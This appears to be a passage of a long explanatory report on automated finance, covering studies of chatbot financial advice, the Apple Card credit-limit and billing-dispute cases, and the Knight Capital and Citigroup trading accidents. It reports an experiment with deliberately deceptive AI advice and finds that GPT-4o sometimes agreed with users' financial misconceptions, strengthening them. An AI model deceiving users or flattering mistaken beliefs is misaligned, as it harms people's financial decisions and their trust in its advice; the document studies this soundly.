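Some participants noticed that the AI was unreliable but still took its advice. Unsure participants who had seen it fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still ended up with its fifth answer. About 40% might have switched anyway because they were so unsure.

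The experiments probably exaggerate how easily a chatbot can mislead someone about money. The first three used psychology students, nobody earned more for being right, and the AI's advice was deliberately deceptive. People relied more on their own judgement in a task closer to real finance. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, South Korean employees who changed their pension portfolios made only about half of the adjustment the AI suggested.

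The result about feedback matters most for finance, because investors rarely get quick, clear feedback. Suppose a chatbot's portfolio earns an average of one percentage point a year less than a good alternative, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of five points. After T years, the average gap has a standard error of 5/√T points, so the shortfall equals two standard errors only after 100 years. An investor could follow the chatbot for her whole working life without learning from the results that it was costing her money, though she could check what it told her about the annual limit on pension contributions in a minute.

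The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants arguing for answers the researchers had assigned them, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional advisers.

### Good principles and simple rules

Much of the financial advice chatbots give is good, but people's readiness to follow it can be a problem when it isn't. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about spending and investing. The researchers put the details of simulated people into these messages and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each simulated person then followed the advice year after year, through job changes, unemployment and market swings.

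Nearly all of them had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Nearly all owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and held proportionally fewer after 45. This is close to what economists' standard theory of lifetime saving recommends, and closer than most of the real people in the survey came. Two other models, one from Google, gave similar results.

The advice was weaker when a person's circumstances changed. After losing a job, the simulated people cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. They also let their portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. A more detailed message that mentioned lifetime planning improved the advice on spending but not on rebalancing.

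GPT-5.2 also recommended a higher proportion of shares to men than to women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the stated gender alone, in otherwise identical messages. Researchers have found both kinds of difference among human advisers too. Choukhmane and colleagues also cite evidence that human advice is often expensive, can be poor and suffers from conflicts of interest.

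These simulations show what would happen if people followed the advice completely. They test the advice against a theory rather than real savers' outcomes.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, examined how much of a client's situation affects the advice. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, investment timeline and stated tolerance for risk, among other things, and asked four OpenAI models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted statistical models that predicted the portfolios from the clients' details. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of predictive weight that each detail carries, then

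feature concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

A chatbot that used ten details equally would score 0.1, and one that used a single detail would score 1. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, scored 0.78 for its recommendations on shares, about the score it would get if one detail carried 88% of the weight. For most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried between 57% and 88% of the weight, and income carried very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly.

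Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse". A client may read a fluent explanation that mentions her age and income and have no way of knowing that they hardly affected the result. Letting the models search the web reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and it made the portfolios from the three GPT-5.4 models more alike across clients. The study doesn't show how many of the invented clients got bad advice, because no one can say what the right portfolio for each would be.

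### One client, two answers

When a chatbot's advice depends heavily on how much financial risk a person says they would take, that answer needs to be reliable. A US survey asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 to choose one of four statements about how much risk they would take, and 41% chose a different statement the second time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used these answers to test seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They described 800 of the surveyed households to each model, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping all other details the same, and asked what percentage of its savings each household should put in stocks.

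The recommendation moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. When the researchers sent the same message twice, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

A 35-year-old with $20,000 to invest might say one day that she is not willing to take any financial risk. The models recommend an average of 4% in stocks to clients who say this. On another day she might choose the next statement up, average risk. One step up raises the recommendation by about 32 percentage points for clients under 40, so the models would advise her to hold roughly 36% in stocks. The last row of the table assumes that stocks return 5% a year after inflation, that her other savings return 1%, and that she keeps the mix constant.

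| | "No risk" | "Average risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended share in stocks | 4% | 36% |
| Amount in stocks | $800 | $7,200 |
| Loss if stocks fall by 30% | $240 | $2,160 |
| Value of her savings after 30 years | about $28,000 | about $41,000 |

Either portfolio might suit her, but she would see only one. Just over half of the under-40s in the survey changed their answer within two years, so she could easily have received the other portfolio.

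Her new answer may reflect a real change of attitude, or just her mood that day. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much weight it deserves:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

The correlation between people's answers in the two years, ρ, was 0.47. The share of the variation in answers that their age, wealth and other details predict, R², was 0.21, so λ is about 0.33. A one-step change in her answer is therefore evidence that her attitude changed by about a third of a step, and her recommended share of stocks should move by about 11 points instead of 32.

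This calculation treats all changes in people's answers as noise, but the 2008 financial crisis came between the two surveys and must have changed some minds. It also assumes that each model would respond correctly if given a client's true attitude. If the answers were far more reliable than the survey suggests, with ρ at 0.8, six of the seven models would still move their advice 30% to 50% too far, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right.

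A good human adviser who noticed the change would ask about it. A scripted test with 200 of the households had the models do the same. A one-step change normally moved the advice by 33.5 points. When the client replied that she had picked the wrong statement, the advice moved by only 1.9 points, and when she confirmed the change, it moved slightly more than usual. Warning the models that such answers are unreliable worked less well. It halved their response to real changes and raised the recommended share of stocks for clients who refused all risk from 4% to 22%. At 22%, the 35-year-old would have $4,400 in stocks against her stated wishes.

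Bakshi and colleagues cite a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did. A client whose attitude to risk really has changed might do better with the chatbot, because human advisers often recommend similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

### Correcting a mistaken belief or strengthening it

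A persuasive chatbot can help people when it is right. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested whether chatbots could correct financial misconceptions, which can lead people to sell in a panic or avoid the stock market. Each participant talked with a chatbot instructed to change their mind about the misconception they believed most strongly. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than their belief in a neutral statement they also discussed. The change was still there ten days later.

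In a second experiment, a chatbot with similar instructions reduced belief by about 49 points compared with an unrelated task. A chatbot that only discussed the misconception made no difference on average, but belief grew noticeably stronger in 27.6% of the people who used it, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. Participants who wrote down their own reasons, without a chatbot, fell about halfway between.

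The chatbot may have strengthened these beliefs by failing to challenge them. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o whether it agreed with common misconceptions, it agreed with some of them on some attempts and disagreed on others. A user who raises a bad idea in an ordinary chat might therefore hear that it is reasonable.

In the first experiment, people with less financial knowledge found the chatbot more credible and changed their minds more. They have the most to gain from a good correction, but a confident error would probably also harm them most. Ross and colleagues measured only beliefs, so it is unclear whether anyone later invested differently.

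### When relying on a chatbot is excessive

Whether someone relies too much on a chatbot depends on the question and on what they would do without it. Someone with no emergency savings, or with everything in one company's shares, would probably be better off following the general advice that GPT-5.2 gave in the simulations. Whether the ideal share of stocks is 50% or 60% matters little to this person. Rejecting the advice because it came from an AI would be underreliance.

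A user relies too much on a chatbot when she assumes that it carefully worked out a precise percentage for her. She can test the recommendation by describing the same finances in a new conversation and changing only her answer about risk, by one step. If the recommendation jumps from 4% to 36%, she needs to consider how large a loss she could bear before acting on either number. Repeating the same question would falsely reassure her, because she would get nearly the same answer whether or not it was good.

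Taking a chatbot's agreement as confirmation is also overreliance. Someone who wants to sell everything after a market fall could instead ask for the strongest case against selling. The experiments on misconceptions suggest this might help, although the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and did not test instructions written by users.

Users have most reason to get a second opinion when they could neither recognise a mistake nor undo it, such as when giving up a guaranteed pension for a lump sum. They may not see the results for decades, and when participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments got no feedback, they followed an AI that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right. A regulated adviser costs money and can also be wrong, but must find out about the rest of a client's finances before recommending anything.

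## The Apple Card dispute: a feared harm and a documented one

An investor can ignore a chatbot's advice, but a credit card applicant must accept the limit the lender's software sets or go without the card. In November 2019 a dispute over such limits led to a public accusation that the Apple Card's algorithm discriminated against women. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination. Three years after that finding, a federal regulator penalised the companies behind the card for failures that had little to do with the algorithm.

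### Two couples and their limits

Apple launched its credit card in the United States in August 2019 with the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got credit and how much. On 7 November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times that of his wife, Jamie. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where most of a married couple's property is legally shared. He described a ruling that "won't be explained, can't be appealed" in tweets quoted in MacDailyNews' *Goldman Sachs faces probe for alleged gender discrimination with Apple Card algorithm* (2019).

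Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his credit limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. According to PaymentsJournal, he added that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction".

In *About the Apple Card*, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote that she had held credit in the US for longer than her husband, had never paid late and had a higher credit score. When she raised this with Apple Card staff, they told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score". After her husband's tweets spread, a manager told her that the bank would raise her limit to match his, again without a real explanation. She took this as proof that rich people usually get their way.

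Within days Goldman had raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before they could appeal.

### A decision that staff could not explain or change

Jamie Heinemeier Hansson noticed what she thought was a mistake but could not get anyone to correct it, so she had little actual control. Like earlier bank customers, she had never set her own credit limit, but she missed being able to argue with whoever did.

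*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Recourse assumes that the lender was right and the applicant has to change, for example by paying off debts, whereas an applicant who contests a decision believes that the lender was wrong about her. Jamie couldn't use "It's just your credit score" for either purpose, because it didn't identify what to improve or which fact to dispute.

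She did reach people, but they had no power to act. Their lack of power may matter more than whether a person is involved at all. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes earlier research in which people thought a decision process was fairer if they could contest it, while human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair they thought it was.

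A human decision-maker wouldn't necessarily have treated her better. Until the 1970s, American credit managers relied on their own judgement and typically required women to find a male co-signer. Lenders introduced statistical scoring partly to limit such bias. A customer could at least argue with the credit manager, which may have made his decisions feel more open to influence than they were.

### How New York looked for discrimination

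For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services looked for two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a characteristic such as sex in a lending decision. Disparate impact means applying a policy that looks neutral but produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. Lenders may still offer different terms to people whose creditworthiness differs.

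Investigators read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. They also analysed Goldman's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. They used regression, a technique that estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome. A simple version for credit limits would be

limit = a + b × credit record + c × woman

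Here "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and "credit record" stands for measures such as debts, income and past payments. c is the average difference in limits between women and men with the same record. If women's limits are $1,000 lower on average but differences in their records account for the whole gap, c is zero.

The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no policy of judging them by different standards. It also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. Each time, the bank identified lawful factors such as missed payments or the share of available credit in use.

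The sample was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for this result. Suppose half of the applicants were women, all applicants received a credit limit, and limits had a standard deviation of $5,000. Chance alone would then rarely produce an average gap of more than about $30. But the department published neither its equation nor the raw difference between women and men, so outsiders can't check which factors it allowed for. It also didn't explain how it identified the women, although Goldman said it did not collect applicants' sex. Analysts often guess sex from first names. If they guess wrong for 5% of each sex and the groups are equal in size, the measured gap is about 10% too small, which would not hide a large difference.

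The department was more critical of how the companies had treated customers. Goldman could explain its decisions to a regulator but had not explained them to the people affected. European law gives people some rights to an explanation and human review of automated credit decisions, but US law, as the department described it, required Goldman to explain only refusals, so a customer who received a very low limit was entitled to less information than one who was refused a card. The department thought Goldman, under pressure to meet a launch date, had not prepared for results that would surprise people. It also thought a quicker review process would have made customers feel more fairly treated.

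During the investigation the companies published a list of the data they used to make decisions and started a programme called Path to Apple Card. It gives some rejected applicants steps to follow, such as reducing their debts, and approves those who complete them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. This form of recourse helps applicants qualify later, but it does little for someone who thinks the bank misjudged her first application.

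### Why spouses can get different limits

Many of the people who complained believed that spouses who share finances are entitled to the same credit terms, but lenders assess each applicant's own borrowing history. The invented couple below has one household income, which both can report because the application form asked for "all sources of income", including a spouse's.

| | Paul | Clara |
|---|---|---|
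| Income reported | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Mortgage | In his name, ten years of payments on time | None in her name |
| Credit cards | Four, with total limits of $40,000 | One, with a limit of $4,000 |
| Balance on latest statements | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Share of available credit in use | 4.5% | 45% |
| Late payments | None | None |

Paul and Clara spend the same amount and pay it off every month, but Clara uses ten times the share of her available credit that Paul does, which lenders tend to see as a sign of financial strain. The mortgage also doesn't count in her favor, even if she pays half of it, and the couple's joint savings appear in neither credit report. A lender can lawfully give Paul a much higher limit, provided it would treat a man with Clara's file the same way.

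This weakens the case that the two couples' tweets seemed to make. The Heinemeier Hanssons' comparison matched their assets but not their credit files, so it could not isolate the effect of sex. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) called it an informal audit because two people with the same assets had received different results.

Clara's file is not a full answer to Jamie's complaint either, because Jamie reported having a longer credit history and a better score than her husband. The department never published the reason for her limit. Goldman raised it 20-fold within days, which suggests that the original limit was far lower than it needed to be, or that the bank preferred the extra risk to the bad publicity.

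Apple also made these comparisons more likely by not letting cardholders add a spouse to an account, so spouses had to apply separately. Apple now lets two people co-own an account with a combined limit, and Goldman may consider both of their records when setting it.

### What a lawful result leaves open

Clara's situation shows how a lender can pass New York's test while women still get less credit. If couples usually put the husband's name on the mortgage, wives will have thinner files. The regression treats a thin file as a legitimate reason for a lower limit, so c can be zero however large the overall gap is. The department acknowledged that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when lenders obey the law, and that its Apple Card findings did not prove otherwise. For example, payday lenders often report unpaid loans but not repaid ones, so reliable borrowers get no benefit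 from repaying.

Goldman's defence that its model did not use sex is also weaker than it sounds. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) summarises research by Kelley and Ovchinnikov in which leaving sex out of a lending model made discrimination worse. This can happen, for example, if women with short credit histories repay more reliably than men with similar histories. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart gives both the same middling rating, which is too low for the women.

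New York examined one bank's decisions in one state over a few months, so its finding doesn't clear other lenders. Blascak and Tranfaglia (2021), in *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits*, studied people who had applied for a mortgage alone. Men's total limits across all their credit cards were about $1,300 higher than women's on average. The difference came mainly from people with very high limits. At the median and below, women's limits were $100 to $300 higher. An earlier version of the paper attributed 87% of the average gap to characteristics having different effects for men and women, and only 10% to differences in the characteristics themselves. It also described the gaps as small in economic terms. Total limits depend partly on how many cards people apply for, so none of this proves that lenders discriminate. But it suggests that wealthy couples like the Heinemeier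 Hanssons are more likely than most to see a large gap in the husband's favour.

Federal law now provides less reason to look for such gaps. In July 2026 a rule took effect that removes liability for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which wrote the rule, argues that the Act never authorised such claims. Housing and civil rights groups are challenging the rule in two lawsuits, but it applies in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026), the two sides in the earlier lawsuit will be filing arguments until January 2027.

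### The disputes that went unanswered

Regulators did document failures in an ordinary part of running a credit card, the handling of billing disputes. When a customer reports a billing error, US law gives the bank 30 days to acknowledge the complaint and at most 90 days to resolve it. In October 2024 the CFPB found that Goldman and Apple had mishandled such disputes on a large scale. The table combines findings from the CFPB's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024) and *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2024).

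| Failure | Company | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged a billing dispute late or not at all | Goldman | about 157,000 |
| Sent its decision late or not at all | Goldman | about 145,000 |
| Held customers liable for charges they said were unauthorised, without a reasonable investigation | Goldman | tens of thousands |
| Failed to pass disputes on to the bank | Apple | tens of thousands |
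| Reported disputed debts to credit agencies too early | Goldman | hundreds |

Many disputes appear in more than one row. The CFPB blamed Goldman's errors on its technology, its internal processes and its staff.

Apple's failure began with a small software change. Customers could dispute a charge by tapping "Report an Issue" on their phone, filling in a form and sending a message. In June 2020 Apple added a second form, telling customers it needed "a little more information about this transaction". If a customer didn't complete the second form, Apple never sent the dispute to Goldman and nobody investigated it. Neither company warned customers that this would happen.

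The companies also misled customers about payment terms. Advertisements led people to expect that an iPhone bought with the card would automatically qualify for interest-free instalments, but they had to choose that option at the checkout. For some months Apple's website did not show the option in browsers other than Apple's Safari. Thousands complained that they had paid interest unexpectedly. Goldman also misled customers about which balance a refund would reduce. Chopra said in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* that this had cost some of them additional interest.

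The CFPB ordered Apple to pay a $25 million penalty and Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty plus at least $19.8 million to customers, for a total of at least $89.8 million. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court ruled on them.

Four days before the launch, Goldman's board received a presentation warning that the disputes system was "not fully ready". But the bank's contract allowed Apple to seek $25 million for every 90 days of delay that Goldman caused. At that rate, the $64.8 million that Goldman eventually had to pay would have covered about 233 days of delay.

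Unlike Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who knew that she had no way to challenge her limit, customers who disputed a charge had a button for doing so. Those who overlooked the second form could easily have believed that the bank was looking into the charge. That belief would have been an illusion of control, although it would have faded once the money failed to come back. The CFPB did not measure how these customers felt.

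The problems with disputes began in August 2019, before the tweets about credit limits spread. They continued throughout New York's investigation of the algorithm and lasted until at least December 2021. Public alarm was a poor guide to where the card was failing its customers, but it led the companies to end the six-month wait for appeals and explain their decisions better.

### What has changed since the penalties

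In September 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, ended its order against Apple early and waived any alleged breaches of it. Apple had already paid the $25 million. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* describes this as one of a series of early terminations before expected staff cuts at the agency. The CFPB's summary of the other case, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, mentions no such release for the bank.

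JPMorgan Chase agreed in early 2026 to replace Goldman as the card's issuer, and MacRumors' *Samsung Debuts Galaxy Card With 5% Cash Back* (2026) reports that the transfer will run through 2027. JPMorgan will then decide who gets credit, and New York's finding about Goldman's decisions won't be evidence about JPMorgan's.

Customers may also lose a useful protection. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people should be able to get a decision reconsidered by a short, published deadline, and that silence should not count as a refusal. The CFPB's order applies a stricter version of this idea to billing disputes. If Goldman fails to acknowledge a dispute on time, it must credit the customer the full disputed amount, without the customer having to chase it. This gives the bank a strong reason to keep its disputes system working. But the order expressly excludes Goldman's successors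 from this requirement, so it will not bind JPMorgan.

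## Two trading accidents: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

In 2012, a trading system at the American broker Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. A smaller accident followed at Citigroup's London trading business in 2022. Neither involved AI in today's sense, because the software followed fixed rules. Regulators published unusually full accounts of both, detailed enough to trace how much control people had minute by minute. Two accidents can't show how often automated trading goes wrong, since firms rarely publicise the errors that their controls catch.

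### The server that Knight missed

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100 each.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the accident to 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function named Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders without end if anyone switched it back on.

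In the summer of 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the same flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" sent the order to the new programme if the server had the new code, but started Power Peg if the server had the old code.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs the new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers and misses the eighth. Nobody checks the work |
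| 1 August, 8:01 | Knight's system starts sending staff automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before trading opens |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server begins sending orders without end. Senior staff see large positions building up |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the other seven servers, which start running Power Peg too |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

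Knight's attempted repair spread the problem because it removed the new code, which was sound, and left the dangerous old code in place. Removing newly installed software is often a sensible response to a sudden fault.

### Ten million dollars a minute

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each order. By the end it had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

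The firm lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. The actual rate must have varied because the attempted repair made the fault worse, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. Like the imagined fault that misdirects 10,000 payments at once, a single mistake affected every order that passed through the faulty part of the system.

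Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, which could have helped, but nothing in the software stopped trading when the account went over it. The monitoring screen gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its ceiling in about one second. That ceiling might have been too low for an automatic stop, because the account also held positions from other sources. But even a stop at $100 million would have taken effect after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost about 7% of the value of its positions, as it eventually did, the accident would have cost about $7 million.

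### How $58 million became $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order system let traders set the size of a basket of shares either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

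According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the value before going on. But a data feed was down, and the software had put −1 in place of the missing index price. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true total.

What happened next depended on two kinds of limit. A hard block cancels any order above a set threshold, and no trader can override it, while a soft block only produces a warning that the trader can dismiss.

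| Stage | Value removed | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancel 58 orders | $248bn | $196bn |
| The trading system does not accept seven orders, because of missing data and closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic controls suspend 242 orders after trading begins | $163bn | about $25bn |
| The trader cancels the rest | most of the remainder | $1.4bn sold |

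Hard blocks and automatic suspensions removed over 90% of the basket's value. This percentage overstates how well the controls worked, because nobody could have sold most of those shares in a day anyway. The FCA found that a block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading would have cancelled every order in the basket. Citigroup had such a block for orders sent straight to an exchange, but not for those sent through its trading algorithms.

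The algorithm was designed to sell in small pieces throughout the day so that large orders would not move prices too much, which gave the trader time to react. After nearly 14 minutes it had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of the value of the shares sold. At that rate, selling the other $25 billion or so would have cost more than $800 million, though further suspensions might have stopped some of the sales. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

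A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the Citigroup accident. The bank's New York desk had used this type of control since 2013, with the limit set at $4 billion. The London desk had only a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock. Citigroup added a basket limit in London within eleven days of the accident.

### 711 warnings in one box

Before the basket left the order system, a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. The trader could cancel everything or press "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down. Sixty-five of the warnings concerned hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of large banks and investment firms.

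The whole list filled 40 screens, and reading it at two seconds a line would have taken about 24 minutes. The most useful line, at the bottom, should have compared the basket's total value with a soft limit of $100 million. Because of the missing data, it showed only that the system could not find the total.

People who see many warnings that need no action tend to stop paying attention to them, which is known as warning fatigue. There is some evidence of it on this desk, where in November 2020 a trader closed a similar warning box and let through orders with the wrong price limits, at a minor cost to the firm. The trader said the box came up often because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal reviews that year also found that managers in related parts of the business did not monitor when traders overrode soft blocks. Without that monitoring, Citigroup could hardly tell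 how many of its warnings were worth reading. Neither regulator established how often the trader in the 2022 accident had dismissed such boxes, so fatigue is a likely but unproven explanation.

Dismissing warnings can seem reasonable to a trader. Suppose a trader sees ten warning boxes a day, and one in 10,000 marks a serious mistake. At 250 working days a year, a trader who dismisses them all will let through one such mistake every four years on average. Reading each box for a minute would take about 167 hours over those four years. The firm would gladly pay for that time to avoid a $48 million loss, but day to day the trader sees each box only as another delay.

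Shorter warnings would help, but the accident suggests that they are not enough. After the trader overrode the list, a second box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. This warning was short and accurate, but the trader pressed "OK". The trader had just seen the expected figure of 58 million and may have treated this last step as a formality. The bookkeeper's case showed the same weakness of approval, but here the person approving the order had also made the mistake.

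At Knight the warnings were too easy to overlook. The 97 emails arrived at about one a minute, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read that type of message. The SEC thought including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the accident.

Hard blocks work without anyone having to pay attention, but firms have to set them at a useful level, and they come under pressure to loosen blocks that interrupt legitimate business. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices swing, it raised the threshold to 15% and did not review it until after the accident. At 5%, the control would have stopped more of the sales. On another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, which they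 didn't know they needed.

### Confidence before the accidents

In 2011 Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it met a new SEC rule on limiting trading risks. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate, believing that it confirmed compliance with the rule, and eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements believed the same.

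Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out mistaken orders.

Citigroup's managers had much more reason to doubt their controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised them repeatedly since 2018, and in November 2020 the firm's own auditors judged only 61% of the controls they tested on this business to be effective. Citigroup was partway through a long repair programme when the accident happened. The trader may still have felt fully in control, because the form was familiar, the figure looked right and the trader could cancel. This is an inference from what people did, since neither regulator asked how they had felt. But nothing in either account suggests that anyone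 trading that morning thought they had lost control before the losses began.

### When a stop button is usable

In both firms, people were able to stop the trading and eventually did. The time this took made a large difference to the cost.

| | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Original mistake | A technician missed a server | A trader used the wrong box |
| Length of erroneous trading | About 45 minutes | Nearly 14 minutes |
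| Loss | Over $460m | $48m |
| Average loss per minute | $10.2m | $3.5m |
| Time until someone at the firm saw a sign of trouble in its positions | Almost none | About 10 minutes |
| Time from then until the trading stopped | About 45 minutes | About 3½ minutes |
| Regulators' fines | $12m | £61.6m |

A rough formula separates the delays:

loss = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

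Based on the average loss per minute, the ten minutes before the Citigroup trader noticed the error cost about $36 million, and the three and a half minutes of trying to cancel cost about $12 million. At Knight, senior staff saw the strange positions almost at once, but the firm spent the next 45 minutes working out what was wrong while SMARS kept trading.

Citigroup was slow to notice because its monitoring failed. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts, each for an order over $25 million. That desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for a cause. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader had found the mistake by luck while checking whether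 a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly.

Once the trader understood the problem, the decision was easy, because the trader had the authority to cancel the order and cancelling was plainly safe. The SEC found that Knight's technicians, by contrast, had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to repair it while it was running. Disconnecting SMARS, which carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, would also have left customers' orders unfilled. Staff who do not know whether they are allowed to cause that disruption have a strong reason to keep looking for the fault.

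Knight's staff also had no safe state to return to, meaning a condition, tested in advance, in which the system can't add to the damage. They went back to the earlier version of the software, which nobody had tested since 2005. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders even if nobody knew the cause. A firm can authorize this in advance. For example, it can put in writing that any technician may disconnect the router if an account exceeds ten times its limit, and that nobody will be blamed for a false alarm.

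Automated trading can go wrong faster than even well-prepared people can respond. If someone at Knight had noticed the fault in 30 seconds and disconnected SMARS in another 30, the firm would still have lost about $10 million at the average rate and made almost 90,000 unwanted trades. Only an automatic limit can keep such a loss small, because by the time people intervene they can only stop it from growing further. Stopping also doesn't reverse the trades already made. Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and Citigroup had sold shares it never meant to sell.

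Automatic limits can also fail unnoticed. In January 2021 Citigroup's technicians switched off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug also disabled the control against repeated orders. Nobody found out until May, when a program began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same stock. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did. By the time staff cancelled the original order, the program had produced more than a million copies. Citigroup had been testing its systems one at a time. Firms therefore need to test their controls regularly, for instance by entering an absurd order in a test version of the whole system.

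### What the regulators charged

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in a case the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on limiting trading risks. The payment was small compared with the loss, which had already left the firm short of capital. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm.

Citigroup's fines were larger than its loss. The FCA charged £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for early settlement. Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures* puts the total at $78.5 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator. The regulators fined Citigroup for years of weak controls as well as one morning's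 trading.

### AI agents that trade

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, noted in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms have so far given autonomous AI mostly lower-risk work such as research. She warned that this could change quickly. If it does, a limit on the size of a position or basket, the simplest protection against the two accidents, will still work the same way whether the order came from a typing error, old code or an AI agent.

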